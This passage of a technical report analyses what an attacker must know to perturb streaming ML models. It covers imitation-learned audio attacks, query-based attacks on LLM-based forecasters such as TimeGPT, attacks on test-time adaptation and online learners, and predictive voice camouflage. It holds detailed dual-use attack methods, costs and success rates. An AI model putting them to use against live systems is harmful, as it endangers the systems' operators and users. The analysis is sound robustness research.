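Researchers in robotics and navigation know this as the imitation gap. The term comes from Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, who studied agents that learn from better-informed teachers. They prove that a student trained to match a teacher's choice probabilities ends up averaging over whatever it can't see:

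$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\big].$$

Here S is the full situation, f(S) is the part of it that the student observes, and π gives the probability of each action. If the attacker divided the clip into short slots and trained the network to choose among them, the average would give 0.2 and 0.8 a probability of one half each. Picking one of the two at random would be right half the time, which is better than always answering 0.5. So part of the damage comes from using squared error, and an attacker could avoid that part without more access to the target.

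The rest is harder to remove, as Weihs and colleagues show with a thought experiment. An agent faces four doors. One has a reward of 1 behind it but opens only with a long code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. The other three are unlocked. One of them, different each time, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two each have a penalty of 2. The teacher knows where the reward of 2 is and always opens that door immediately. A student who imitates this teacher picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, on average. The student would do better to enter the code and collect 1, but the teacher never demonstrates doing so.

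The same thing can happen to an attacker. Suppose a burst succeeds 90% of the time at the ideal time for the coming command, and 10% of the time at the ideal time for the other command. A student who picks between the two times at random succeeds half the time. A burst at some third time may succeed 70% of the time for either command, which would make it the best choice for a student who can't yet tell the commands apart. But the expert never demonstrates it, because it has the whole recording and can always pick the ideal time for the coming command.

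*RAIL* (2026), a paper on imitation between agents that observe different things, gives a sufficient condition for a student to match its teacher exactly: given what the student observes, the teacher's extra information must not affect the teacher's action. Here the attacker is the student and the offline expert is the teacher, so given what the attacker has observed so far, the rest of the recording must not affect the expert's next move. The quadratic forecaster in the previous section satisfies this condition, but speech probably doesn't.

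More training data can't make up for the missing information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) bounds how much worse a student can perform than its expert over T steps. The bound is proportional to T²(ε + δ), where ε is the student's learning error and δ reflects how much of the expert's private information the student can't infer from the past. Better training reduces only ε. The bound describes the worst case under several assumptions, so it doesn't predict the gap in any particular attack.

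### Remedies that need more access

Another weakness of behaviour cloning is that the student learns only from situations the expert gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how errors can compound as a result. After one mistake, the student may reach a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make another. If it errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, it can make up to T²ε expected mistakes in T steps. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, this is up to 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to others.

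In Gong and colleagues' experiment, noise doesn't change what the speaker says, so the input doesn't drift in this way. But the expert chose its five start times as a set, so if the first burst comes at the wrong time, the best times for the other four may change. The network learned only from clean recordings paired with complete solutions, so its training included no examples of how to recover.

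A live attacker's own noise could also confuse the network. Gong and colleagues imagine a smartphone near the target that listens and plays bursts of noise, and its microphone would pick up those bursts along with the speech. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on live transcription, assumes that the attacker can't recover the clean speech once the noise is playing. Its attacker therefore bases the perturbation only on what it heard before the noise began.

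Ross and colleagues' remedy for compounding errors is an algorithm named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first student on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new student on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

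The student now learns from its own mistakes as well as the expert's successes. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the number of additional mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T². In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at driving in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

Gong and colleagues mention DAgger as a possible improvement but didn't try it. In their setting, step 3 means running the expert again on a partly attacked recording to find where the remaining bursts should go. Each run is a new search that requires new queries to the target. If the attacker did this after each of the first four bursts, at 750 queries per search, one round over 20,000 recordings would take 60 million queries, compared with 15 million for the original demonstrations on the same assumptions. Baronov and colleagues' imitation method uses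 the target's gradients only once, to compute the stored perturbations, but DAgger would need them again in every round.

DAgger does not close the imitation gap either, because the expert who answers the new questions still knows the rest of the recording. In Weihs and colleagues' experiment on the four-door problem, methods that only imitate, including DAgger, scored −0.59. Their own method, ADVISOR, scored 1, the best a student can do without knowing where the good door is. ADVISOR trains a second student only by imitation and compares it with the expert. Where the two disagree, the expert is probably using information that the student lacks, so the main student relies less on imitation there and learns more from rewards.

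To use ADVISOR, an attacker would have to run the network's own attempts against the target during training, as well as the expert's searches. This would also bring back the single late reward that imitation was meant to avoid. ADVISOR might still help, because the network can keep imitating the expert wherever the expert's choices are predictable.

Another approach is to give the expert less information. Weihs and colleagues varied how far experts and students could see in a grid where the agent has to find a goal. Students did nearly as well as possible when the expert could see as far as they could, and much worse when it could see even slightly further, though the largest differences in vision didn't always produce the worst students. *RAIL* adapts the expert to the student, while *Racing the Clock* (2026), a paper on robots that search for objects, varies how much the planning expert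 knows about the scene.

An attacker could build such an expert by searching for start times that work well across many commands with the same beginning. The expert would then demonstrate the cautious burst that succeeds 70% of the time in the example above. But in each search, the attacker would have to test candidate start times on many recordings and know which continuations are likely. Xie and colleagues use no expert and train their network directly through the target model.

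### Does the required knowledge follow from the expert?

According to Gong and colleagues, the knowledge an attacker needs "follows exactly the chosen expert policy". This is roughly right for knowledge of the target model. An attacker who imitates FGSM needs gradients, while one who imitates differential evolution needs only confidence scores. Plain behaviour cloning requires no further knowledge of the target, because the attacker's network learns from stored solutions without querying it.

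What the attacker must know also depends on which model it runs the expert on. In *A Practical Black-Box Attack Against Autonomous Speech Recognition Model*, the attacker sees only the target's labels, uses them to train a surrogate, and runs differential evolution on the surrogate. Gong and colleagues' expert needed the target's confidence scores because it searched on the target directly. Remedies such as DAgger and ADVISOR require longer access.

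The claim also doesn't distinguish between preparation and the attack itself. In the voice-command experiment, an attacker needs quite different things at each stage:

| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Labels and confidence scores for millions of queries | No access to its outputs |
| Speech | Over 20,000 recordings of the ten commands | The command so far |
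| Clip boundaries | Visible in the files | The moment at which the target's clip begins |
| Delay | An estimate | The actual time from hearing speech to the noise reaching the target |
| Acoustic path | Nothing, because the experiment added noise digitally | How the room and equipment alter speech and noise |

Once training is over, the attacker no longer needs the target's outputs, so blocking its queries at that point wouldn't stop the attack. Replacing the model might stop it, if the learned start times don't work on the new one.

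The remaining rows of the table cover knowledge that the attacker can't get from any expert. Gong and colleagues gave the attacker generous access to data, taking its training recordings from the same 80% of the dataset that they used to train the target. The 43.5% success rate comes from recordings that the target had trained on but the attack network hadn't. On the 20% that neither had trained on, the network reached 42.2%, so the attack's success doesn't depend on the target having memorised the recordings. But all the recordings come from one dataset, and the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do with recordings of other speakers or from other microphones.

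Xie and colleagues offer some evidence on this for transcription. They trained each attack network on one of two English speech collections, which differ in accents and recording quality, and tested it on both. The networks did about as much damage on the unfamiliar collection as networks trained on it. But their attacker had access to the target's gradients during training, and it altered whole stretches of speech instead of choosing when to play five bursts.

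Every recording in the experiment lasts exactly one second, after padding where necessary, so clip boundaries are easy to overlook. The network starts at the first sample and measures its start times from there, but a live attacker would have to work out when the target begins its clip. The network may tolerate some error, since it responds to the speech and the recordings begin with different amounts of silence. Before the speech begins, though, it can rely only on elapsed time. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which attacks live speech recognition, treats both the words and their timing as unknown. It plays a sound before the speech that is designed to work whatever is said and whenever the speech starts.

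The 0.01-second delay in the experiment covers only the interval between the network's updates. In a room, sound takes about that long to travel 3.4 metres, and the attacker's microphone and loudspeaker add their own delays. An attacker who knows the total delay can compensate by playing each burst earlier, but must then choose the burst after hearing less of the command.

Gong and colleagues ignore how sound weakens and distorts as it travels, to concentrate on how the attacker makes decisions. Their tests at different amplitudes suggest that an unexpected change in loudness would do little harm to the learned attack, but they didn't test echoes or distortion by the loudspeaker. The 43.5% result therefore applies to noise that reaches the model exactly as the attacker planned it.

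## How much must the attacker know about the target model?

Gong and colleagues' attacker had no access to gradients but could collect millions of confidence scores before the attack. Other researchers have attacked time-series models using full knowledge of the weights, only a forecasting service's outputs, or plain random noise. Few experiments vary only the attacker's access, so most comparisons also reflect differences in the attack method, its goal or its number of queries.

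### With gradients

Knowing the weights doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Baronov and colleagues attacked a recurrent network (LSTM), a convolutional one (ResCNN) and a transformer (PatchTST) on three public datasets with two labels each. The table gives the percentage of test series whose label changed, with a limit of 0.3 to 0.4 on the change to each point of the normalised data. The iterative version of GENADA, their own attack, applies its generator network several times instead of once.

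| Dataset and target | FGSM | BIM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
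| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |
| Average | 47.5 | 79.9 | 70.8 | 73.7 |

On GunPoint, FGSM changed almost none of the convolutional network's labels, while BIM changed almost all of them with the same access, so an evaluator who tried only FGSM would greatly overestimate the network's robustness. BIM did poorly against the recurrent network on PowerCons, where iterative GENADA changed six times as many labels. The GENADA figures slightly overstate the method's performance, since each is the best result among several generator designs.

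GENADA needs the target's gradients only during preparation. Its generator G reads a series x and returns one number per measurement, and the perturbation is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh\big(G(x)\big),$$

which can't exceed the budget because tanh lies between −1 and 1. In training, the target's weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts G until the target assigns the opposite label. Every adjustment sends a gradient back through the target. After training, the attacker replaces tanh with the sign function, so that each measurement moves by the full ε, and no longer needs the target.

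Baronov and colleagues call the setting black-box and assume the attacker has no access to the model or its weights. This is true of the attack itself, but they acknowledge later in the paper that training the generator takes white-box access. They also report that generators still work when their architecture differs from the target's, so the attacker can choose the generator's architecture freely. However, an attacker without the target's gradients would need a generator that is trained against one classifier and also fools another.

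### With numerical outputs

A forecaster outputs numbers, so anyone who can query it can measure how much a change in the input moves the forecast. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used this to attack three kinds of forecaster related to language models. LLMTime writes the measurements as digits and has a general model such as GPT-4 continue the sequence. Time-LLM converts the series into a form that an existing language model can process. TimeGPT has a similar design but was trained only on time series, and its developer sells access to it. The attacker had no access to the models' weights, the training data or the true future values.

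Their attack, Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA), works as follows:

1. Submit a window X and record the forecast.
2. Add a small random signal θ to the window and submit it again.
3. Measure how far each forecast is from a target series 𝒴, which consists of random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the input.
4. Estimate the gradient from the difference, and use its signs to move every measurement by the full budget.

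Choosing noise as the target means the attacker doesn't need the correct answer. The gradient estimate is

$$g=\frac{L\big(\mathcal Y-f(X+\theta)\big)-L\big(\mathcal Y-f(X)\big)}{\theta}.$$

The numerator is a single number and θ has one entry per measurement, so the signs of g either match the signs of θ or are all reversed. From the two queries, the attacker learns only which of these two patterns to use. Estimating the whole gradient by changing one measurement at a time would take 97 queries for a window of 96 measurements.

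DGA is crude but cheap. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, which uses DGA to test an attack detector, reports that a TimeGPT subscription costs $99 a month for 10,000 calls. That covers 5,000 windows at two calls per window, 103 at 97 calls, and 13 at the 750 queries per input that Gong and colleagues' search uses.

The same study compares query access with gradient access. Its target is TimesFM, a forecaster whose weights Google has published. Here the model reads 256 hourly values of electricity use in northern Illinois and predicts the next 48. All four attacks used the same perturbation scale. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the forecasts explain.

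| Attack | Access | Mean absolute error | Increase | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.257 | | 77.4% |
| DGA | Queries | 0.425 | 65% | 59.0% |
| FGSM | Gradients | 0.534 | 108% | 43.5% |
| BIM | Gradients | 0.651 | 153% | 21.8% |
| PGD | Gradients | 0.665 | 159% | 16.1% |

Measured by mean absolute error, the attack with query access did about 40% as much damage as the strongest attack with gradient access. This is the most direct comparison of access levels for a forecaster in this report, but the attacks differed in more than access. The white-box attacks pushed the forecast towards zero, while DGA, as Liu and colleagues define it, pushes it towards noise. DGA also gets very little information from its queries, and an attacker who made more of them could probably close part of the gap.

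DGA's effect also varied widely between targets. TimeGPT's error rose by 28% on data from electricity transformers and by 175% on Romanian electricity consumption, while Time-LLM's error rose by between 16% and 43%. The researchers made sure the attacks succeeded before testing their detector on them, so these figures may be higher than an attacker could usually expect. A version of the attack that changed only 40% of the measurements kept most of its effect on TimesFM, raising the error to 0.403 instead of 0.425.

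### With labels only

An attacker learns much less from each query when the classifier returns only a label, without confidence scores. Suppose a small change to a sensor series lowers the model's confidence in "normal" from 0.98 to 0.97. An attacker who sees the scores learns that the change helped, but one who sees only the labels gets "normal" both times and can't tell whether it did.

Labels become informative near the decision boundary, so a label-only attack like the one Kocal and colleagues describe has to search there. To find the boundary, the attacker can blend a series labelled "normal" with one labelled "faulty" and look for the mixture at which the label switches. If each query halves the interval, the attacker can locate the switch in ten queries to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two series. The attacker must then find out which small changes near that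 point alter the label, and each of these queries also has only two possible answers.

The same can happen with a forecaster if the attacker sees only a decision based on its forecast, such as whether a trading system buys. Gong et al. and Liu et al. both relied on numerical outputs, so their results don't show how well an attack would work with decisions alone. The attacker can also use the labels to train a surrogate, as in the speech recognition attack mentioned in the previous section.

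### With a surrogate

An attacker who can't get gradients from the target model can compute them on a surrogate model instead. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one time-series classifier could also cause errors in a classifier with a different architecture. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi, in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, trained a student network to reproduce the target's outputs and computed the attack on the student. This works even for targets that have no gradients, such as a classifier that compares each new series with stored examples.

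A surrogate can match the target's forecasts and still be a poor guide to its weaknesses. The quadratic forecaster from earlier predicts 3 × newest − 3 × middle + oldest. On a flat stretch, a surrogate that just repeats the newest measurement makes the same forecasts. But an attack computed on this surrogate changes only the newest measurement. With a limit of 0.1 per value, it raises the target's forecast by 0.3, while an attacker who knew the real weights could raise it by 0.7. The attacker has to query the target on series that aren't flat to see the difference. More generally, a surrogate needs training data that show how the target responds to the kinds of changes the attacker plans to make.

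### With no access at all

Random noise shows how much damage a perturbation does without any knowledge of the model. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise of the same intensity as DGA, whose scale they set at 2% of each dataset's mean. Across eight models and five datasets, DGA caused a larger mean absolute error than noise in 37 of 40 cases. How much larger depended heavily on the case:

| Target and data | No attack | Random noise | DGA |
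|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4, Istanbul traffic | 0.779 | 0.864 | 1.214 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.368 | 0.413 | 0.556 |
| LLMTime with GPT-4, exchange rates | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.199 |
| TimeGPT, transformer data (ETTh1) | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.198 |

In the first two rows, the perturbation chosen with two queries does four or five times as much damage as random noise. In the third row, noise does nearly two thirds as much damage as the attack, and in the last row neither does much. The comparison would be stricter if the noise also moved every measurement by the full budget, in random directions, because it would then differ from DGA, as the formula defines it, only in the directions, which DGA uses the two queries to choose.

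Liu and colleagues also conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than smaller specialised ones. But the two specialised models had trained on half of each dataset, while TimeGPT and LLMTime had not trained on any of the datasets. The difference in robustness may therefore come from the training data rather than the use of a language model.

### Why a live stream allows fewer queries

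All of these query attacks submit variations of the same window, but a live target processes each window only once. DGA needs the forecasts for both X and X + θ, but an attacker who adds θ to the live input never sees what the target would have forecast from the clean X. They can only compare the forecast with those for the windows before and after, which contain different measurements.

The attacker could still learn something by averaging. Suppose they shift the newest measurement up or down by 0.1 at random, and each shift moves the next forecast by 0.3 in the same direction. If the forecasts also vary naturally with a standard deviation σ of 3, the uncertainty in the estimated effect after n steps is 3/√n. To bring this down to half the effect size e, the attacker needs

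$$n=\frac{4\sigma^2}{e^2}=\frac{4\times 3^2}{0.3^2}=400$$

steps. With hourly data, this takes nearly 17 days and reveals the model's response to only one of its inputs. All the while, the attacker is disturbing the stream in a way that someone may notice.

Searching beforehand on recorded data and a replica of the target is much more practical. An attacker can download TimesFM or open their own TimeGPT account, but the replica also has to match the operator's preprocessing and any fine-tuning on private data. An attacker who can strike only a few times may use the same replica to choose when to attack.

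The speed of the stream determines whether the attacker can also consult a replica during the attack. A subscription of 10,000 calls a month allows about 14 calls an hour, enough for seven DGA estimates between hourly meter readings. In speech, the next sample arrives before any remote service can answer, so the attacker needs a local replica or a network trained in advance, like Gong and colleagues'.

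### When the model keeps changing

A replica goes out of date if the target keeps learning. Operators may want a model to adapt when a sensor drifts or conditions no longer resemble the training data. Test-time adaptation updates the model using only the unlabeled inputs it receives. The main studies of attacks on test-time adaptation use image classifiers, but the same questions about what the attacker knows apply to streaming models.

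One common adaptation method changes how the network applies batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A fixed model uses means and standard deviations stored during training, whereas an adapting model recomputes them from the current batch of test inputs, so each input affects how the model processes the others. Suppose a layer receives the values 1, 2 and 3 from three users and a fourth value from the attacker. If the attacker's value is 2, the layer turns the third user's 3 into +1.41. If the attacker's value is 10, the same 3 becomes −0.28, even though the attacker never touched the third user's input.

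Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) turned this into an attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Their attacker adds malicious images to a batch of 200 so that the model gives another user's image a wrong label that the attacker chose. The success rates below are for the least and most vulnerable of six adaptation methods.

| Data | Malicious images in the batch | Success rate |
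|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 23% to 26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 83% to 93% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 58% to 81% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 93% to 99% |

The same approach can degrade the whole batch. With 20 malicious images, the error rate on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 43–48% to 70–79% for the three methods in the main results. In these tests, the malicious images could look like anything. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255, they needed 32 malicious images instead of 16 to be nearly certain of success on ImageNet-C.

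The attacker doesn't need to know the training data or, in most of the experiments, the adaptation method. But they know the model's weights just before it adapts to the batch, and they can see everyone else's images in that batch. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example. On a stream, this access also assumes that the attacker submits last, because they must see the rest of the batch before tailoring their inputs to it. Wu and colleagues accept that such full knowledge may be hard to get in practice and propose optimising against public images instead.

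### A weaker attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that assumptions like these can exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows the model's architecture and initial weights, as with a well-known public model, but not its current weights. The attacker can't read other users' data, monopolise the stream, or poison the model before adaptation begins, as an earlier attack did. Every query also counts towards the attack budget, because repeated queries from one user could trigger an alert.

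If each query updates the model, an attacker can't search by querying the same input many times, because each query reaches a slightly different model. When the target is a live forecaster, the model may stay the same, but the input changes between queries. In both cases, the attacker never gets two outputs that differ only because of the perturbation.

Su, Li and colleagues work around this with a surrogate that starts from the initial weights and learns during the attack. After each query, the attacker adjusts the surrogate so that its probabilities for the attacker's own inputs match the target's, then uses its gradients to compute the next malicious inputs. The surrogate is only as current as the attacker's last query, but in their tests it gave results comparable to white-box access. The method needs the target's probability for each label, so it wouldn't work unchanged on a service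 that returns only labels.

The attacker also lacks the other users' images, which Wu and colleagues used to measure the damage. Su, Li and colleagues instead measure it on the attacker's own malicious inputs. They reason that harm to these inputs carries over to other people's data if both come from the same distribution. They therefore add a penalty that keeps the network's internal representation of the malicious inputs close to that of ordinary ones. Without the penalty, the malicious inputs drifted far from ordinary data and the attack became less effective.

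The attacker's knowledge of the update rule also matters. Many adaptation methods adjust the weights to make the model's predictions more confident. Su, Li and colleagues attack these methods with inputs on which the model is very unsure. A simple defence is to ignore uncertain inputs during adaptation, so they also designed a version of the attack that makes the model confident in a wrong label.

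When Su, Li and colleagues tested existing attacks under the stricter rules, adaptation methods proved more robust than earlier work had suggested. Their own attack outperformed the earlier ones despite having less access. The earlier attacks therefore owed some of their strength to unrealistic access, but adaptation is still vulnerable without it. Su, Li and colleagues also suspect that Wu and colleagues' malicious images exploit the normalisation of one batch more than the adaptation of the weights. This matters on a stream because only damage to the weights carries over to later batches.

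### Steering a model that learns online

An attacker who can keep interfering may prefer lasting damage of this kind. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) analyses a model that trains continuously on labelled data while an attacker alters the labels. The attacker wants the model to learn a false function, but incurs a penalty C for large alterations. Attacking a forecaster that trains on its own stream in this way requires no separate access to the labels, because each new measurement is the label for an earlier forecast.

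For a linear model that learns from very large batches, the best attack moves the model a fraction d of the way from the correct function to the attacker's, where

$$d=\frac{1}{1+C}.$$

The model ends up a quarter of the way to the attacker's function if C = 3, and halfway if C = 1. Suppose the attacker's function is the correct one with every sign reversed, so it always gives the wrong one of two labels. The model's weights then settle at (1 − 2d) times their correct values. At d = 0.25 (C = 3), they are half their correct size but still have the right signs, so every label is correct. At d = 0.6 (C ≈ 0.67), they are −0.2 times their correct values, so every label is wrong. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 0% as C drops below 1, and an operator who monitored only accuracy would get no warning beforehand.

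With small batches the change is more gradual, but the attack is stronger at the same value of C. For C = 1, Margiotta and colleagues derive a shift of 75% when examples arrive one at a time and 55% when they arrive in batches of ten. The attack is weaker in batches because the attacker can't tailor the change to each example and must instead use one that suits all ten on average. Partial access also weakens the attack. If the attacker can alter only half of each large batch, the shift at C = 1 drops from 50% to 33%.

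The analysis also shows how quickly a copy of the weights can become outdated. In the linear experiments, each update closes on average 2% of the remaining distance between the model and its resting point. If an attacker copies the weights and then starts a constant attack, the model will be 64% of the way to its new resting point after 50 updates. An attacker who knew the starting weights, the update rule and all the data could recompute the current weights at any time, but on a shared service the attacker usually lacks the other users' data.

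Margiotta and colleagues compared four attackers with different knowledge:

- A constant attacker always makes the same alteration, chosen in advance by simulating the model's training on past data.
- A greedy attacker knows the current weights, the current batch and the update rule, and plans one update ahead.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker sees the current input and weights but has to discover by trial and error how the model learns.
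- A clairvoyant attacker also knows the entire future stream.

Each attacker's score was the sum of the model's remaining distance from the false function and a penalty for the alterations. The constant attacker did worst. The greedy attacker did almost as well as the clairvoyant one for the two simpler models, and clairvoyant attacks on the neural network were too hard to compute. The reinforcement-learning attacker needed longer streams and more computation, and for the neural network it could observe only the final layer. In tests of the greedy attack on image classifiers, accuracy collapsed at a critical attack strength, as the theory predicts. None of the models had a defence.

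Against these learners, knowing the model's current state and how it updates helped the attacker far more than knowing future data. But in the theory and the synthetic experiments, every example is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the attacker can already learn from past data what future data will be like on average. In a time series, consecutive measurements depend on each other, and conditions can change. Margiotta and colleagues leave both complications to future work.

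## What must the attacker know about input that has not arrived yet?

Future input matters more in speech or video than it did for Margiotta and colleagues' learners. A perturbation that works on one second of the stream may have no effect on the next, and the attacker has to choose the next perturbation before the input arrives. The attacker can try to predict a suitable perturbation, prepare one that works on almost any input, or compute one so fast that the input barely changes between observation and attack.

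### Predicting the perturbation

In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021), the attacker is a speaker who wants privacy. A loudspeaker plays quiet noise during a conversation so that a speech recogniser connected to a hidden microphone produces a garbled transcript. A neural network uses the last two seconds of speech to generate half a second of noise, which starts playing half a second later. The noise played between 2.5 and 3.0 seconds therefore depends only on the first 2.0 seconds of speech.

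Chiquier and colleagues train the network to maximise the recogniser's expected loss:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x_t+g_\theta(x_{t-h-d})),\,y_t\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|g_\theta\|_\infty<\varepsilon .$$

Here x_t is the speech up to time t, y_t is its transcript, f is the recogniser and g is the attack network, with weights θ. The noise length h and the delay d are both 0.5 seconds. The budget ε is 0.8% of the speech's peak amplitude. The researchers keep the recogniser's weights fixed and use its gradients to adjust θ. They generate noise for a whole recording before computing the loss, because the transcripts have no time stamps. Training used 100 hours of transcribed speech and took about two days on eight graphics cards.

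This attacker needs the recogniser's weights and a large collection of typical speech beforehand, but no offline expert. During the conversation, the attacker needs only two seconds of recent speech.

Chiquier and colleagues look for noise that works across the possible continuations of the speech. They consider it infeasible to forecast the speech itself and then attack the forecast, because too many different sentences could follow.

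The earlier example of two commands that begin alike shows why hedging can pay. A burst timed for one command succeeds 90% of the time if that command comes and 10% if the other does, while a safer burst succeeds 70% of the time either way. An attacker who forecasts the speech bets on the likelier command. If that command has probability p, the bet succeeds with probability

$$0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.8p,$$

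which beats the safe burst only if p is above 0.75. Training on the recogniser's loss can find the better option in both cases, including the safe burst that an offline expert never demonstrates.

### How much of the offline attack survives

Chiquier and colleagues compared their attack with random noise and with two versions of PGD. Offline PGD has the complete recording. Late PGD computes a perturbation for the speech just heard and adds it to the speech that follows. This test overstates how well late PGD would work in real time, because computing the perturbation for two seconds of speech took at least 3.13 seconds. The predictive network used in their attack needed 0.014 seconds.

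The table shows word error rates, which are the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The middle column is for DeepSpeech with a program that removes noise before recognition.

| Attack | DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech with denoiser | Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 12.1 | 3.8 |
| Random noise, equal volume | 12.8 | 12.2 | 3.9 |
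| Random noise, 12.5 times the amplitude | 47.1 | 12.2 | 70.3 |
| PGD, applied late | 20.5 | 27.7 | 44.4 |
| Predictive attack | 80.2 | 47.0 | 28.0 (transferred) |
| PGD, offline | 100.9 | 28.0 | 94.5 |

On plain DeepSpeech, the predictive attack raised the error rate by 68.9 percentage points and offline PGD raised it by 89.6. The predictive attacker therefore achieved 77% of the offline increase without having heard the words under attack, compared with 10% for late PGD. Part of the remaining gap arises because the attacker's network has too little speech to work with during the first 2.5 seconds of each recording, which leaves a quarter of a ten-second recording unperturbed.

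In the denoiser column, the predictive attack did far more damage than offline PGD, so PGD must have missed much stronger perturbations and isn't a true upper limit. Chiquier and colleagues retrained their network with the denoiser in place, while PGD ran for 30 steps on each recording. PGD ran for only 10 steps against plain DeepSpeech, so the best offline attack there may also be stronger than the PGD result in the table.

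The Wav2Vec2 column mixes two levels of access. Chiquier and colleagues reused the network they had trained on DeepSpeech, but computed both PGD attacks on Wav2Vec2 itself. The 28.0 therefore reflects both prediction and transfer, and the fact that it is below late PGD doesn't show how much prediction alone helps. It does show that transfer weakens the attack considerably, although the attack still worked much better than random noise of equal volume. Both recognisers date from 2021 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current products.

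In another test, the researchers swapped the noise between recordings, and DeepSpeech's error rate fell from 80.2 to 35.0. Most of the added errors therefore depended on matching the noise to the particular speech, but about a third remained after the swap.

Longer words were generally easier to disrupt. "Remembered" became nearly unrecognisable to DeepSpeech, while "held" and "often" were hardly affected. Chiquier and colleagues suggest that long words may have more structure to predict. Human listeners made only 4% more errors with the noise playing.

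Prediction is still in use against newer targets, as in Xie, Cullen and colleagues' 2026 attack on live transcription.

### Covering the opening words

Exposing the first seconds of speech matters more if the speaker wants to prevent voice cloning, because a cloning program may need only a short sample. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines prediction with a fixed perturbation to protect those seconds.

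Their target is the speaker encoder, the part of a cloning program that converts a speech sample into a numerical description of the voice. The perturbation moves this description towards a different speaker, chosen in advance, so that the clone sounds like that person. VSMask works in two stages:

1. When someone starts speaking, it adds a prepared "header" to the opening.
2. Once it has enough speech, a predictive network similar to Chiquier and colleagues' takes over and generates each further stretch of the perturbation.

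To compute the header, Wang and colleagues cut recordings of the protected speaker to the length of the opening, then used PGD to find one perturbation that changes the encoder's description of all the clips. This is feasible partly because the opening is short. They added the header to the training recordings before training the predictive network, so that the header and the network work together.

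They also tried to avoid prediction by repeating a short fixed perturbation throughout the speech, but this worked only when the perturbation was loud. Longer patterns tended to overfit, so they worked on the training recordings but not on new speech. The cloner could also record the repeated pattern during a pause and remove it from the rest of the audio.

Wang and colleagues report that the full system worked against three cloning models, and that none of the cloned voices deceived speaker-verification software or human listeners. They assume complete knowledge of the cloning model and clean recordings of the speaker. People who protect their own voices can easily provide clean recordings, and they know when they start to speak, whereas an attacker who targets a stranger has to detect when the speech starts.

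### One perturbation for any input

To compute a universal perturbation like the VSMask header, the attacker collects typical inputs in advance and searches for one perturbation that raises the average loss across them. The attacker still needs to know what kind of input to expect.

Cao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Towards targeted audio-agnostic adversarial attacks to end-to-end ASR models*, studied universal perturbations against three designs of speech recogniser. They found perturbations that make a recogniser output a chosen transcript, even for utterances not used to compute the perturbation. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, used universal perturbations to fool software that identifies people by voice. A later paper, *Real-time, Robust and Adaptive Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker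 Recognition Systems*, reports an average success rate of 90% and an attack that launches 100 times faster than input-specific attacks. It also proposes adjusting the perturbation's strength to each utterance, which makes it less noticeable but requires the attacker to know something about the utterance.

A perturbation can work on any recording and still fail if it starts at the wrong moment. The quadratic forecaster from earlier, which predicts 3 × newest − 3 × middle + oldest, gives a simple example. Suppose an attacker repeats the pattern (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) along the stream without knowing where the forecaster's window begins:

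| Changes to oldest, middle and newest value | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | +0.7 |
| −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | −0.1 |
| +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | −0.5 |

The pattern is ideal for one alignment but lowers the forecast for the other two, so on average it raises the forecast by only 0.03. Adding 0.1 to every value raises every forecast by 0.1, a seventh of what the attacker could achieve by aligning the pattern with a single window.

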